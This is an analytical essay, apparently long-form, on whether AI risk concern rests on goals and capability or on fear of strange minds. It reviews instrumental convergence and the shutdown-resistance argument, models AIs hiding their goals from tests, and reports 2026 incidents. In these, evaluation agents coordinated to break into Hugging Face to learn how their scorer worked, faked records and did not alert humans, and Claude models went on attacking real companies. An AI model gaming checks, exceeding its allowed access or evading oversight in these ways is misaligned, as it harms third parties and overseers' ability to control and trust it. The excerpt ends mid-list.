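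Hanson reported that people more worried about AI tended to give AI experiences less moral weight. In this survey, the people most concerned about AI risk were more willing than others to believe that machines' experiences could matter enormously. If their concern came from a low opinion of AI experiences, they should have been less likely than other effective altruists to believe this. They may have expected a future with far more digital minds, and someone can value those minds while still wanting humans to decide which ones to create.

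## Does the concern rest on goals and capability, not strangeness?

A person can value machine minds and still be afraid of them, if the fear is about what they would do. Defenders of AI risk concern say that theirs is a fear of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything.
2. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
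3. Training may not give an AI system the goals its developers intended.
4. An agent that is capable enough wins its conflicts with others.

None of these premises refers to foreign origin or to silicon. The third refers to AI systems because developers train them, but people also try to train soldiers, employees and children. Someone can still believe a neutrally worded premise for biased reasons, so each one needs its own support.

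### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent agent may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

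Many people first object that a truly intelligent being would see that cruelty is wrong. Bostrom notes that David Hume would have disagreed, because Hume thought beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about any future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this, but says the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being, an AI might plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

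Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with a story about birds in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The birds evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird explains that thirteen is correct and nine is not, and that an alien with other aims isn't disagreeing with her about this. The alien could count the stones accurately and still not care whether the number was prime.

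The orthogonality thesis covers which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which sets out Yudkowsky's view, stresses that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as AIs that make paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair. A keyboard can produce any string of letters, but people mostly type words, and developers trying to build a helpful assistant are likewise not picking a mind at random. The first premise does give us a reason not to count on intelligence alone to make an AI kind.

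Bostrom's paper does discuss how strange an AI could be. He pictures all possible minds as a space in which human minds form a small, tight cluster, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. He writes that an AI's motives could be far less human than a space alien's. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of them. A critic could reasonably quote this to show that he portrays AI as potentially stranger than an alien.

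Bostrom warns readers not to assume that an AI will have human motives, including bad ones. He uses Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed that the monster would be attracted to human women. Readers who accept the warning have less reason to expect an AI to crave revenge or enjoy dominating people, which are the fears most obviously borrowed from stories about slaves and invaders.

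### The chess robot that resists shutdown

Steve Omohundro's standard example for the second premise is a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stop people turning it off, because it plays no chess when it is off. He says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to protest. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on his Self-Aware Systems website, explains that the robot would also defend its goal by resisting anyone who tried to make it want to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

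In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He was therefore predicting what happens if designers take no precautions, and he wanted designers to take them.

Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with very different ambitions do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their plans. On this account, an AI could take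 power without any urge to do so.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside and there is nothing better to do, the agent never has a reason to stop.

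There are exceptions, some of them important. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. Self-Aware Systems adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent with rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalries would develop. He predicts unlimited expansion for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose. This does not rule out the future Robin Hanson expects, in which many AIs compete and hold one another to the law.

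*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), published by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises a more basic objection. A chess program looks for the best option within its "search space", the set of possibilities its designers defined. These are moves on a board, and guarding the power cable isn't one of them. The project concludes that extra computing power would never lead the program to consider anything outside the game. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's robot has to be more than a very good chess program. The objection is weaker against AI agents that write and run code or use the internet, because their options can include actions that affect whether they keep running.

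Mark Waser, another early critic, argued that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so highly capable agents would tend towards it. Cooperation is useful to an agent surrounded by equals. Bostrom answers that an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, but would turn on them if it expected more digits from destroying them. The same could be true of a human ally with a single ambition. Omohundro has applied his reasoning to animals, people, companies and political groups that follow simple goals, and has compared the chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

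### Whether training works and who wins

Developers train today's leading AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers inside them until their outputs score well, not by writing in goals line by line. Different goals can earn the same score. For example, a system rewarded for answers people like might learn to value truth or to value approval, and nobody could tell which until it was asked a question where a false answer would please people more.

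Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what training will make an AI want, and they think training will almost certainly go wrong in some such way. According to the summary of their argument in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, the AI's wants will probably not include harming people but will have nothing to do with people's welfare either, and an AI with superhuman abilities will pursue them to the full. The reviewer complains that the book often reasons by analogy and that it is hard to tell how literally to take the analogies. The complaint matters because the third premise, that training *may* fail, is easy to accept, but the book's argument depends on failure being close to certain. The behavior of AI systems so far is better evidence of how likely failure is than any analogy.

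The problem also occurs in human institutions. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch staff for meeting aggressive sales targets, which were a proxy for what the managers wanted. The staff responded by opening millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, also part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Such an AI would have little reason to leave us the land and energy we live on. In *Book Review*, Aaronson compares this with what our own species, the dangerous one in his comparison, did to woolly mammoths and to moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand.

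The fourth premise is close to true by definition, since "capable enough" means able to win. The dispute is over whether an AI will reach that point and whether people will be able to stop it first. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A review in the law and national security publication Lawfare replies that they have not proved this, and that the outcome depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last could change the answers to the others, because developers might get better at training, or weaker AIs might help people defend themselves.

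Outgroup thinking could easily affect the estimate of who would win, since calling AIs a "second species" puts them all on one side. Clever people could perhaps overpower everybody else if they joined forces, but they mostly don't think of themselves as a group, and AIs might not either. But the premise doesn't require AIs to unite, since a single system with a large enough lead might win alone.

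### Changing one thing at a time

One test of whether the argument depends on strangeness is to apply it to a familiar person, such as a general who was born in the capital and went to school with half the cabinet. Nobody can infer his goals from his intelligence. Whatever they are, he will need money and loyal troops, and he will have to stay out of prison. The military academy tried to make him loyal to the constitution and may have failed. If enough of the army follows him, he wins. The argument works as well for the general as for an AI, and it is one reason constitutions divide power among several people.

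The table below illustrates this comparison with made-up numbers. The risk is the chance that the agent's goals seriously conflict with other people's, multiplied by the chance that it would prevail if they did.

| Case (illustrative numbers) | Strange? | Chance of serious goal conflict | Chance of prevailing | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general who could use AI to carry out a coup | No | 30% | 50% | 15% |
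| An AI with equally doubtful goals and equal power | Yes | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| An equally powerful but benevolent alien mind | Yes | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| An alien mind with doubtful goals and little power | Yes | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| A familiar, friendly leader with the general's power | No | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Replacing the general with the AI changes nothing. The risk falls from 15% to 0.5% if the strange mind is benevolent, and to 0.3% if it is weak.

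The table shows that defenders who say they care only about goals and capability should fear the general as much as the AI and have little fear of the benevolent alien. If they give the AI a higher number, they should explain why. The table can't prove that strangeness is irrelevant, because the formula leaves it out.

If someone puts the AI's chance of goal conflict at 60%, its risk doubles to 30%, twice the general's. She may have good grounds, such as knowing a lot about how generals turn out and very little about AIs. Strangeness then matters because it raised her estimate of goal conflict. If she can give no grounds, Hanson's diagnosis looks more plausible. She could write down the same four premises in either case, so a reader can't tell from them whether she has good grounds.

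The table also leaves out how bad it would be to lose. A dictator needs people to tax and command, and he needs the same air they do, so most of his subjects usually survive him. An AI with no use for people might not keep them alive. That is a strong reason to fear the AI more, even if the two percentages are equal. But this reason depends on what the winner needs rather than on how foreign it is, since a foreign dictator needs much the same things as a local one.

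Joe Carlsmith argues that some differences warrant fear, and that "not all fear is hatred". His example is Bob, who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob acquires a lot of power, Carlsmith says, it is fine to hold your babies close, and often fine to try to control him too. Bob warrants this fear even if he is the same race, nationality and species as his neighbours.

Critics of othering don't need to defend Bob, since their own moral objections rely on some differences mattering. They think it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave. But the example works partly because Carlsmith tells us what Bob likes. George Canning also told the House of Commons what enslaved people's minds were like, and he was wrong. The example shows that fear of someone different can be justified, but we need evidence about an AI to judge whether it would resemble Bob in the relevant way.

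### What defenders say about coups and strange minds

If the concern rests on goals and capability, its defenders should also worry about familiar humans with too much power, and some do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Someone planning a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might not. A leader could make these systems loyal to himself, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

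Davidson and his colleagues fear presidents, generals and the heads of AI projects, who are hardly outsiders. The AI systems in this scenario do exactly what someone wants, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. This is good evidence that people can worry about AI without regarding it as the enemy. It is weaker evidence about people who fear only AIs and have never given human coups much thought.

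Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of prejudice in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the book's supplement. They say they care about the welfare of minds in general, "even if it runs on transistors rather than biological neurons", and would consider it a betrayal if humanity created machines that think and feel and then enslaved them. They also want people to build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about how to do it, and they call a future locked into 21st-century values dystopian. They had an obvious motive to sound welcoming, since they wrote the page to rebut an accusation. But they could have rebutted it just by saying that people don't want to be killed, and people averse to strange minds would be unlikely to want superintelligence built eventually.

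Soares had already taken this position in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023). He would count it as a win if the future were full of artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he could barely understand. He distinguishes narrow desires, such as his own for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as the wish that everyone, aliens included, should get what they enjoy. He doesn't care whether an AI likes vanilla, but he does want it to share the broad desires. He thinks these come from human nature and that few other minds would have them. We may be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her fond of us.

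He illustrates the danger with a parable in which some AI engineers reassure one another that their system's values will at least be complex. The system becomes superintelligent, burns every human and alien child within reach for fuel, and fills the galaxies with intricate puppet shows that no conscious being is there to watch. He is replying to people who expect any successor to humanity to create something worthwhile, such as the AI researcher Richard Sutton, whom the supplement quotes asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all.

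Soares has also written that he expects AI built with anything like current methods to do far worse with the universe than a random alien species would. A xenophobe would presumably rank the aliens below the AI. Soares might say that evolved creatures are more likely than an AI to share the values he cares about. That would be a judgement about goals, although it also relies on the aliens resembling us in having evolved.

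Yudkowsky and Soares call their position a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", meaning that people who want a diverse future can't give absolute power to a mind that would wipe out everyone else. Its defenders should be uneasy that opponents of immigration similarly argue that a tolerant country can't admit people who wouldn't be tolerant in return. Those opponents often say this about whole religions whose members mostly live peacefully with their neighbours. The AI argument isn't wrong just because the immigration argument is, and one difference is that nobody proposes giving immigrants absolute power. But both arguments depend on a prediction about how the newcomer would behave. The claim that "most possible minds" would not share our tolerance is a weak basis for that prediction, because developers choose which minds they try to build.

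Some people who worry about AI dispute the prediction. In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that humans care at least a little about what other creatures want, even creatures too weak to affect them. A tiny amount of such concern might save us, since an AI with the resources of many galaxies could let people live while giving up almost none of them. Soares restated the objection in terms of probability. Humans are the only advanced minds we have seen, and they turned out slightly kind, so perhaps the chance that another advanced mind would be slightly kind starts at about 50%. Arguments about the peculiarities of human evolution might reduce it to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%.

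Soares doubted that humans have this simple kind of concern at all, and thought that people who set out to help a very alien species could easily ruin it by granting its wishes. Another commenter said he would spend a large part of what he owned to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* describes a reason for an AI to spare us that doesn't require kindness. The AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't in a simulation or being watched by aliens, and preserving life on Earth would take relatively few of its resources, so sparing us would be the safer choice.

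Christiano still thought that if AI took over, there was about a 50% chance of it killing billions of people. He and Soares disagreed about how much a powerful AI would care about the weak, but neither suggested that it would care less because it was made of silicon.

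## When is difference evidence of danger?

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares could disagree so widely about how kind a powerful AI would be because neither had one to examine. Anyone estimating the goals of an unbuilt system has to reason from how developers will make it, and often the main thing they know about that process is that it differs from the one that made people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to share few of our concerns largely because it will not have evolved as we did. An AI's difference from people, which was supposed to have nothing to do with the fear, therefore serves as evidence about its goals.

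Using strangeness as evidence of danger is the weakest point in the defenders' reply, but it isn't always a mistake. A mushroom picker who finds a species she has never seen leaves it alone, without any hostility toward it, because she doesn't know enough to rule out poison. But ignorance sets no upper limit on caution. Hanson complained in Quillette that our fears of AI "expand to fill the vacuum left by our lack of knowledge". The picker can at least look up how many of the local species are poisonous, but nobody has comparable figures for advanced AIs.

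### A worked example

Bayes's rule shows how much evidence should change someone's mind. They multiply the odds they gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Suppose she knows only that an agent is very capable, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its goals seriously conflict with people's, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that it came from a process very different from human birth and upbringing. If she thinks such an origin is four times as probable for an agent with conflicting goals as for one without, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If she thinks it is 20 times as probable, the chance rises to about 69%. If she thinks it is equally probable for both, the chance stays at 10%, because the origin is then not evidence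 either way.

Nobody can measure this ratio by counting advanced AIs, so people have to estimate it, and a dislike of strange minds could easily inflate their estimate. One safeguard is to ask how the process that produces an AI is supposed to affect its goals. Being made of silicon is no reason to put the ratio above 1, but it is a reason if developers reward whatever looks good to them, which may not be what is good for them. The ratio should fall if they fix that problem.

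Next, the developers give the AI ten chances to gain something by cheating people. Suppose an AI with compatible goals behaves well 95% of the time, and one with conflicting goals 60% of the time. Each good result multiplies the odds that the AI's goals conflict by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and ten in a row multiply them by about 0.01. But some AIs with conflicting goals might recognize the tests. The last column of the table shows the result if half of all AIs with conflicting goals always recognize the tests and then behave exactly as a compatible AI would.

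| Likelihood ratio for origin (illustrative) | Chance of conflict before the tests | After ten good results, if no AI recognizes the tests | After ten good results, if half of the conflicting AIs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 20 | 69% | 2.2% | 53% |

If no AI recognizes the tests, good results soon outweigh the first judgement about origin. People who started at 10% and 69% both end up close to zero, and Hanson's diagnosis would fit someone who still insisted on 69%. If half of the conflicting AIs can hide their goals, even a thousand good results can't do much more than halve the odds of conflict, so the first judgement about origin still has most of its influence. The disagreement is then mainly about whether an AI could recognize a test and would behave differently outside it, which researchers can investigate.

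Misbehavior in a test is also evidence of danger, even for someone who doesn't treat an AI's strangeness as evidence. An AI with conflicting goals misbehaves in 40% of these tests and a compatible one in 5%, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the AI has conflicting goals by eight. Someone who gave no weight to the AI's origin and put the probability at 10% should raise it to 47%.

### Judging people by their group

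A landlord also uses origin as evidence when he turns away foreign applicants because he thinks foreigners are more likely to leave without paying. Most people think he acts wrongly, even if his belief is sincere.

People who worry about AI share some of the landlord's problems. He has little evidence, perhaps two bad tenants and some stories, and their evidence includes no system of the kind they fear. His mistakes may leave an honest family with nowhere to live. Needless caution about AI could delay the medical advances that Matthew Barnett hopes for, and it could wrong the AIs themselves if they have interests. The landlord also overlooks individual differences when he doesn't ask for references. Someone who says that "AIs" will have alien goals, without looking at how a particular company trained a particular system, makes much the same mistake.

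Even if the landlord knows nothing else about an applicant, he knows that she is human, so she gets tired, can feel ashamed and probably loves her children. People of different nationalities have so much in common that nationality should rarely change his estimate much. Nobody can assume an AI has any of these traits just because it is intelligent.

Developers can also investigate an AI far more thoroughly than a landlord may investigate a tenant. They can run it through thousands of invented situations, study the numbers inside it and retrain it. They therefore have less excuse than he does for relying on origin. But their suspicion need not end in exclusion, because they may be able to fix what they find. (Joe Carlsmith's worry about brainwashing applies here if the AI has interests of its own.)

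Human groups and AIs also differ in their history. People have justified enslaving, expelling and killing others by inferring that members of a group were dangerous, and they were often as wrong as George Canning. That record is a reason to distrust such inferences about human beings, even when they are backed by statistics. AIs have no such history of persecution, but the record also shows how badly people judge groups they fear, and people are the ones judging AI too.

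### Do AI risk stories assume that all AIs are on the same side?

"Outgroup homogeneity" is psychologists' term for the tendency to see members of another group as more alike than members of one's own. Barnett found something like it in stories about AI takeover. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he said the essay had missed part of Hanson's complaint. Hanson objects to the idea that AIs are wicked, and also denies that they would form a natural coalition against humans, any more than clever people form one against everyone else.

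Barnett's example was a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which "Alex" is sometimes one copy of an AI model and sometimes all the copies together. He argued that if the copies don't automatically share a cause, a revolt is as hard for them as it is for people, because a plotter has to tell others about the plan and any of them might report it. An AI trained to catch deception by other AIs would have no strong reason to join the deceivers, because it doesn't have to see itself as an AI fighting humans.

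This is a good criticism of any story that puts all the AIs on one side without explaining why. Even copies of one model could be rivals if each wanted the same resources for itself, although their goals would be identical in one sense.

However, people might not be safe even if AIs don't unite against them. One participant in an online discussion of Hanson's views pointed out that European colonizers took land from native peoples even while fighting one another. Alliances between members of the two groups don't necessarily help either. Thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, and Spain ended up ruling both peoples. Hanson describes a similar possibility in his Quillette essay, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other people's property and most humans might be killed or starve. He thinks any group with enough force might attempt this, with or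 without AI.

People also disagree about whether humans could break up an alliance of AIs. Humans could offer a reward to any AI faction that sided with them, and a single such faction could inform on all the others. The usual reply is that a very powerful faction might expect to win a large share of the world's future resources by fighting, and humans are unlikely to make a believable offer of that much.

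### Acting together without group feeling

AIs could also act together without loyalty to one another. If two copies of a model receive the same information and reason the same way, each can predict what the other will do by working out what it would do itself.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with thirteen language models. Each model played single-round games against copies of itself, with no way to communicate, knowing only that the other players were running the same model. The researchers compared the joint result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In two-player games the two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always beat this benchmark. Gemini got the best possible joint result in five of the seven types of game. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which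 each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. (GPT-5.6 Luna's gains in that game were smaller.)

The benchmark was fairly easy to beat because it was the worst of each game's symmetric equilibria. All the games were between copies, so the scores can't separate the effect of knowing the other player is a copy from a general habit of cooperating.

Being identical was a handicap when the players had to choose different actions. Several of the smaller models got nearly the worst possible results in those games because both copies kept making the same choice. In games between teams of two or three agents with three actions each, most models fell below the benchmark. A takeover would presumably require many AIs to play different roles, the task these models did worst. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost,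 and real AIs might be able to talk to each other.

Different models may also cooperate better if they process language in similar ways. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of models play eight games and scored how similarly the models in each pair represented the same texts internally. In one game, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint. The most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar pairs. More similar pairs also wrote stories and poems that were less original. The least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so models with the same maker and name don't necessarily process language similarly.

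Similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used the same kind of score, from 0 to 1, to compare models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' similarity averaged 0.875 in the earlier stages of processing a problem but only 0.274 in the later stages, where they were producing an answer. Untrained models, whose internal values were random, scored higher overall than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from how engineers build these systems rather than from what the systems learn.

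Shared mistakes may be a more immediate danger than shared plans. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The three models come from rival companies, but their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason, and some of the answers may have leaked into that data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they had the same developer, were similar in size, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

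These results weaken Barnett's point about AIs that developers train to catch deception. Such an AI might miss the deception even if it has no wish to protect the deceiver, because both have the same blind spot.

AI models also show signs of something like group feeling. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled and 17.4% when they were labeled as fellow AIs. When they were labeled as human, the rate was 11.8%, but the difference from 13.3% could be due to chance. The models therefore trusted other AIs slightly more but did not clearly distrust humans.

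The models were less likely to follow other AIs from a rival family. Models outside the GPT family followed the seven other AIs only 6.9% of the time when those were labelled as GPT models. The rate was lowest, at 4.2%, when a model was told that it belonged to Group Blue and the others to Group Green. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing, since Tajfel's participants showed it too. Soffer and colleagues found that most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

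So AIs can take sides, as the agents in a 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face seem to have done when they called themselves "the swarm". But a group label can divide AIs from one another as easily as unite them against people.

### How human are current language models?

The likelihood ratio in the worked example depends on what the "different process" is. Developers train language models first on an enormous amount of human writing and then on human judgements of their answers. No human mind develops this way, but the training material comes from people, so the resulting model may still resemble a human mind.

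In some tests the models' values look very human. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. Nine American and Chinese models answered all the questions, another model answered a tenth of them, and 47 Americans answered a much smaller selection, about 110 questions each. On average, the models and the people favoured the values in almost exactly the same order (a correlation of 0.99). The models also hardly differed from one another, whereas correlations between individual people ran from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that spread is probably noise, because each person answered so few questions.

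In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The result was less comforting, because the models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A correlation shows whether models and people rank values in a similar order, but it doesn't measure how strongly they hold them, and Huang and colleagues noticed that their models gave higher scores than people did. Models may rank values much as people do but express them more emphatically. Being at the edge of the human range also isn't a sign of hostility, since an unusually kind person would be there too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bunching to developers deliberately training models to be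 stable and controllable.

Neither study shows what a model would do with real power. In Huang and colleagues' study, models' questionnaire answers about their values were only weakly related to the options they chose (a correlation of about 0.3). People showed a similar gap, with a correlation of about 0.4.

Models can also imitate other people's values. In psychology's standard theory, values form a circle, with values that tend to conflict, such as power and benevolence, on opposite sides. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models told to hold particular values reproduced the circle closely. The models have evidently learned how human values relate to each other, but they could know this without sharing those values, as an actor can understand a character's values without sharing them.

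In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared what words mean to models and to people. Twenty people and five models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, such as movement and emotion. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners matched that of the person telling them a story. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this about as well as the human ratings did, and larger models came closer to people. Models and people differed most on how much a word had to do with living things, emotion and social life.

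A defender of AI risk concern might find that worrying, because these are the aspects of meaning most closely connected with caring about others. But how a model rates words doesn't show whether it cares about anyone, and the newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, so some of the gap may close as models improve. Lappin (2026) reviews research in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and concludes that even fluent models tend to handle language differently from people. This is also weak evidence about goals, because two minds can process a sentence differently and want the same thing.

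This research supports a lower likelihood ratio for today's language models than for a mind we know nothing about. It can't justify a ratio of 1, because most of it measures what models understand about people, and someone can understand people well and still swindle them.

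## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown?

Companies now give AI models tools and leave them to work alone for days. In 2026, several models broke rules in ways that harmed people outside the companies that built them.

In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Robin Hanson wrote in 2023 that people strongly controlled, tested and monitored AI systems, and that they had not "seen AIs develop or express substantially hostile intentions toward us". He concluded that it would be immoral to control AIs' minds merely because they might someday become capable and different. By early October 2026, his claim about hostility had held up fairly well, but the one about control had not.

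But AI risk concern never depended on hostility. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected harm from systems indifferent to people. An incident supports their view if the AI pursued something its developers did not want and was capable enough for that to matter, and it supports a fear of the other if hostility or an alien outlook played any part.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each AI agent (a copy of a model that works by itself with software tools) received a program with a known flaw and had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

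OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of cases, no one can retrieve the flag using the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without using the flaw, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

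METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several reasons. The numbers are rough because the researchers had no time to check the AI's sorting closely.

OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, but the agents clearly pursued a different goal, a passing score. Many of them recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Defenders of AI risk concern had warned of this kind of failure, which resembles what Wells Fargo staff did with their sales targets.

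Pursuit of a score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One was reluctant to give up its remaining time but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and this training may be the reason.

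These volunteers differ from Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. Several agents accepted the end of their own runs, some after concluding that they had little chance of passing anyway. This is consistent with Omohundro's reasoning, in which survival is a means to a goal. That reasoning also suggests that self-preservation will be weaker in a system that cares whether other copies succeed.

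The agents' goals mattered because the agents were capable enough to reach private code and database records at a company that had nothing to do with the test. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with far more time. But METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period it studied ended. Some wasted effort on a hunch that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to their test. Many runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at the same time on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

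The agents showed little sign of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). His opinion carries some weight because he works for Hugging Face, the victim. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart the company's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative.

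The agents were not open with people either. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records. The fakes METR found were small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer, and agents seldom wrote about hiding anything from humans.

These AI systems did show a kind of group loyalty. They called one another "peers", spoke of "the collective", and sometimes reported a problem to the message board instead of to a person. Like Tajfel's participants, they seem to have favoured their own group without disliking the other one. Their messages, long strings of capitals and abbreviations, look alien, but their motives were like those of students who cheat in exams they think they can't pass and tell themselves that everybody else is doing it.

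METR didn't look specifically for hostility, and its account may be too favourable to the agents. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

### Claude and the real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

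Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.
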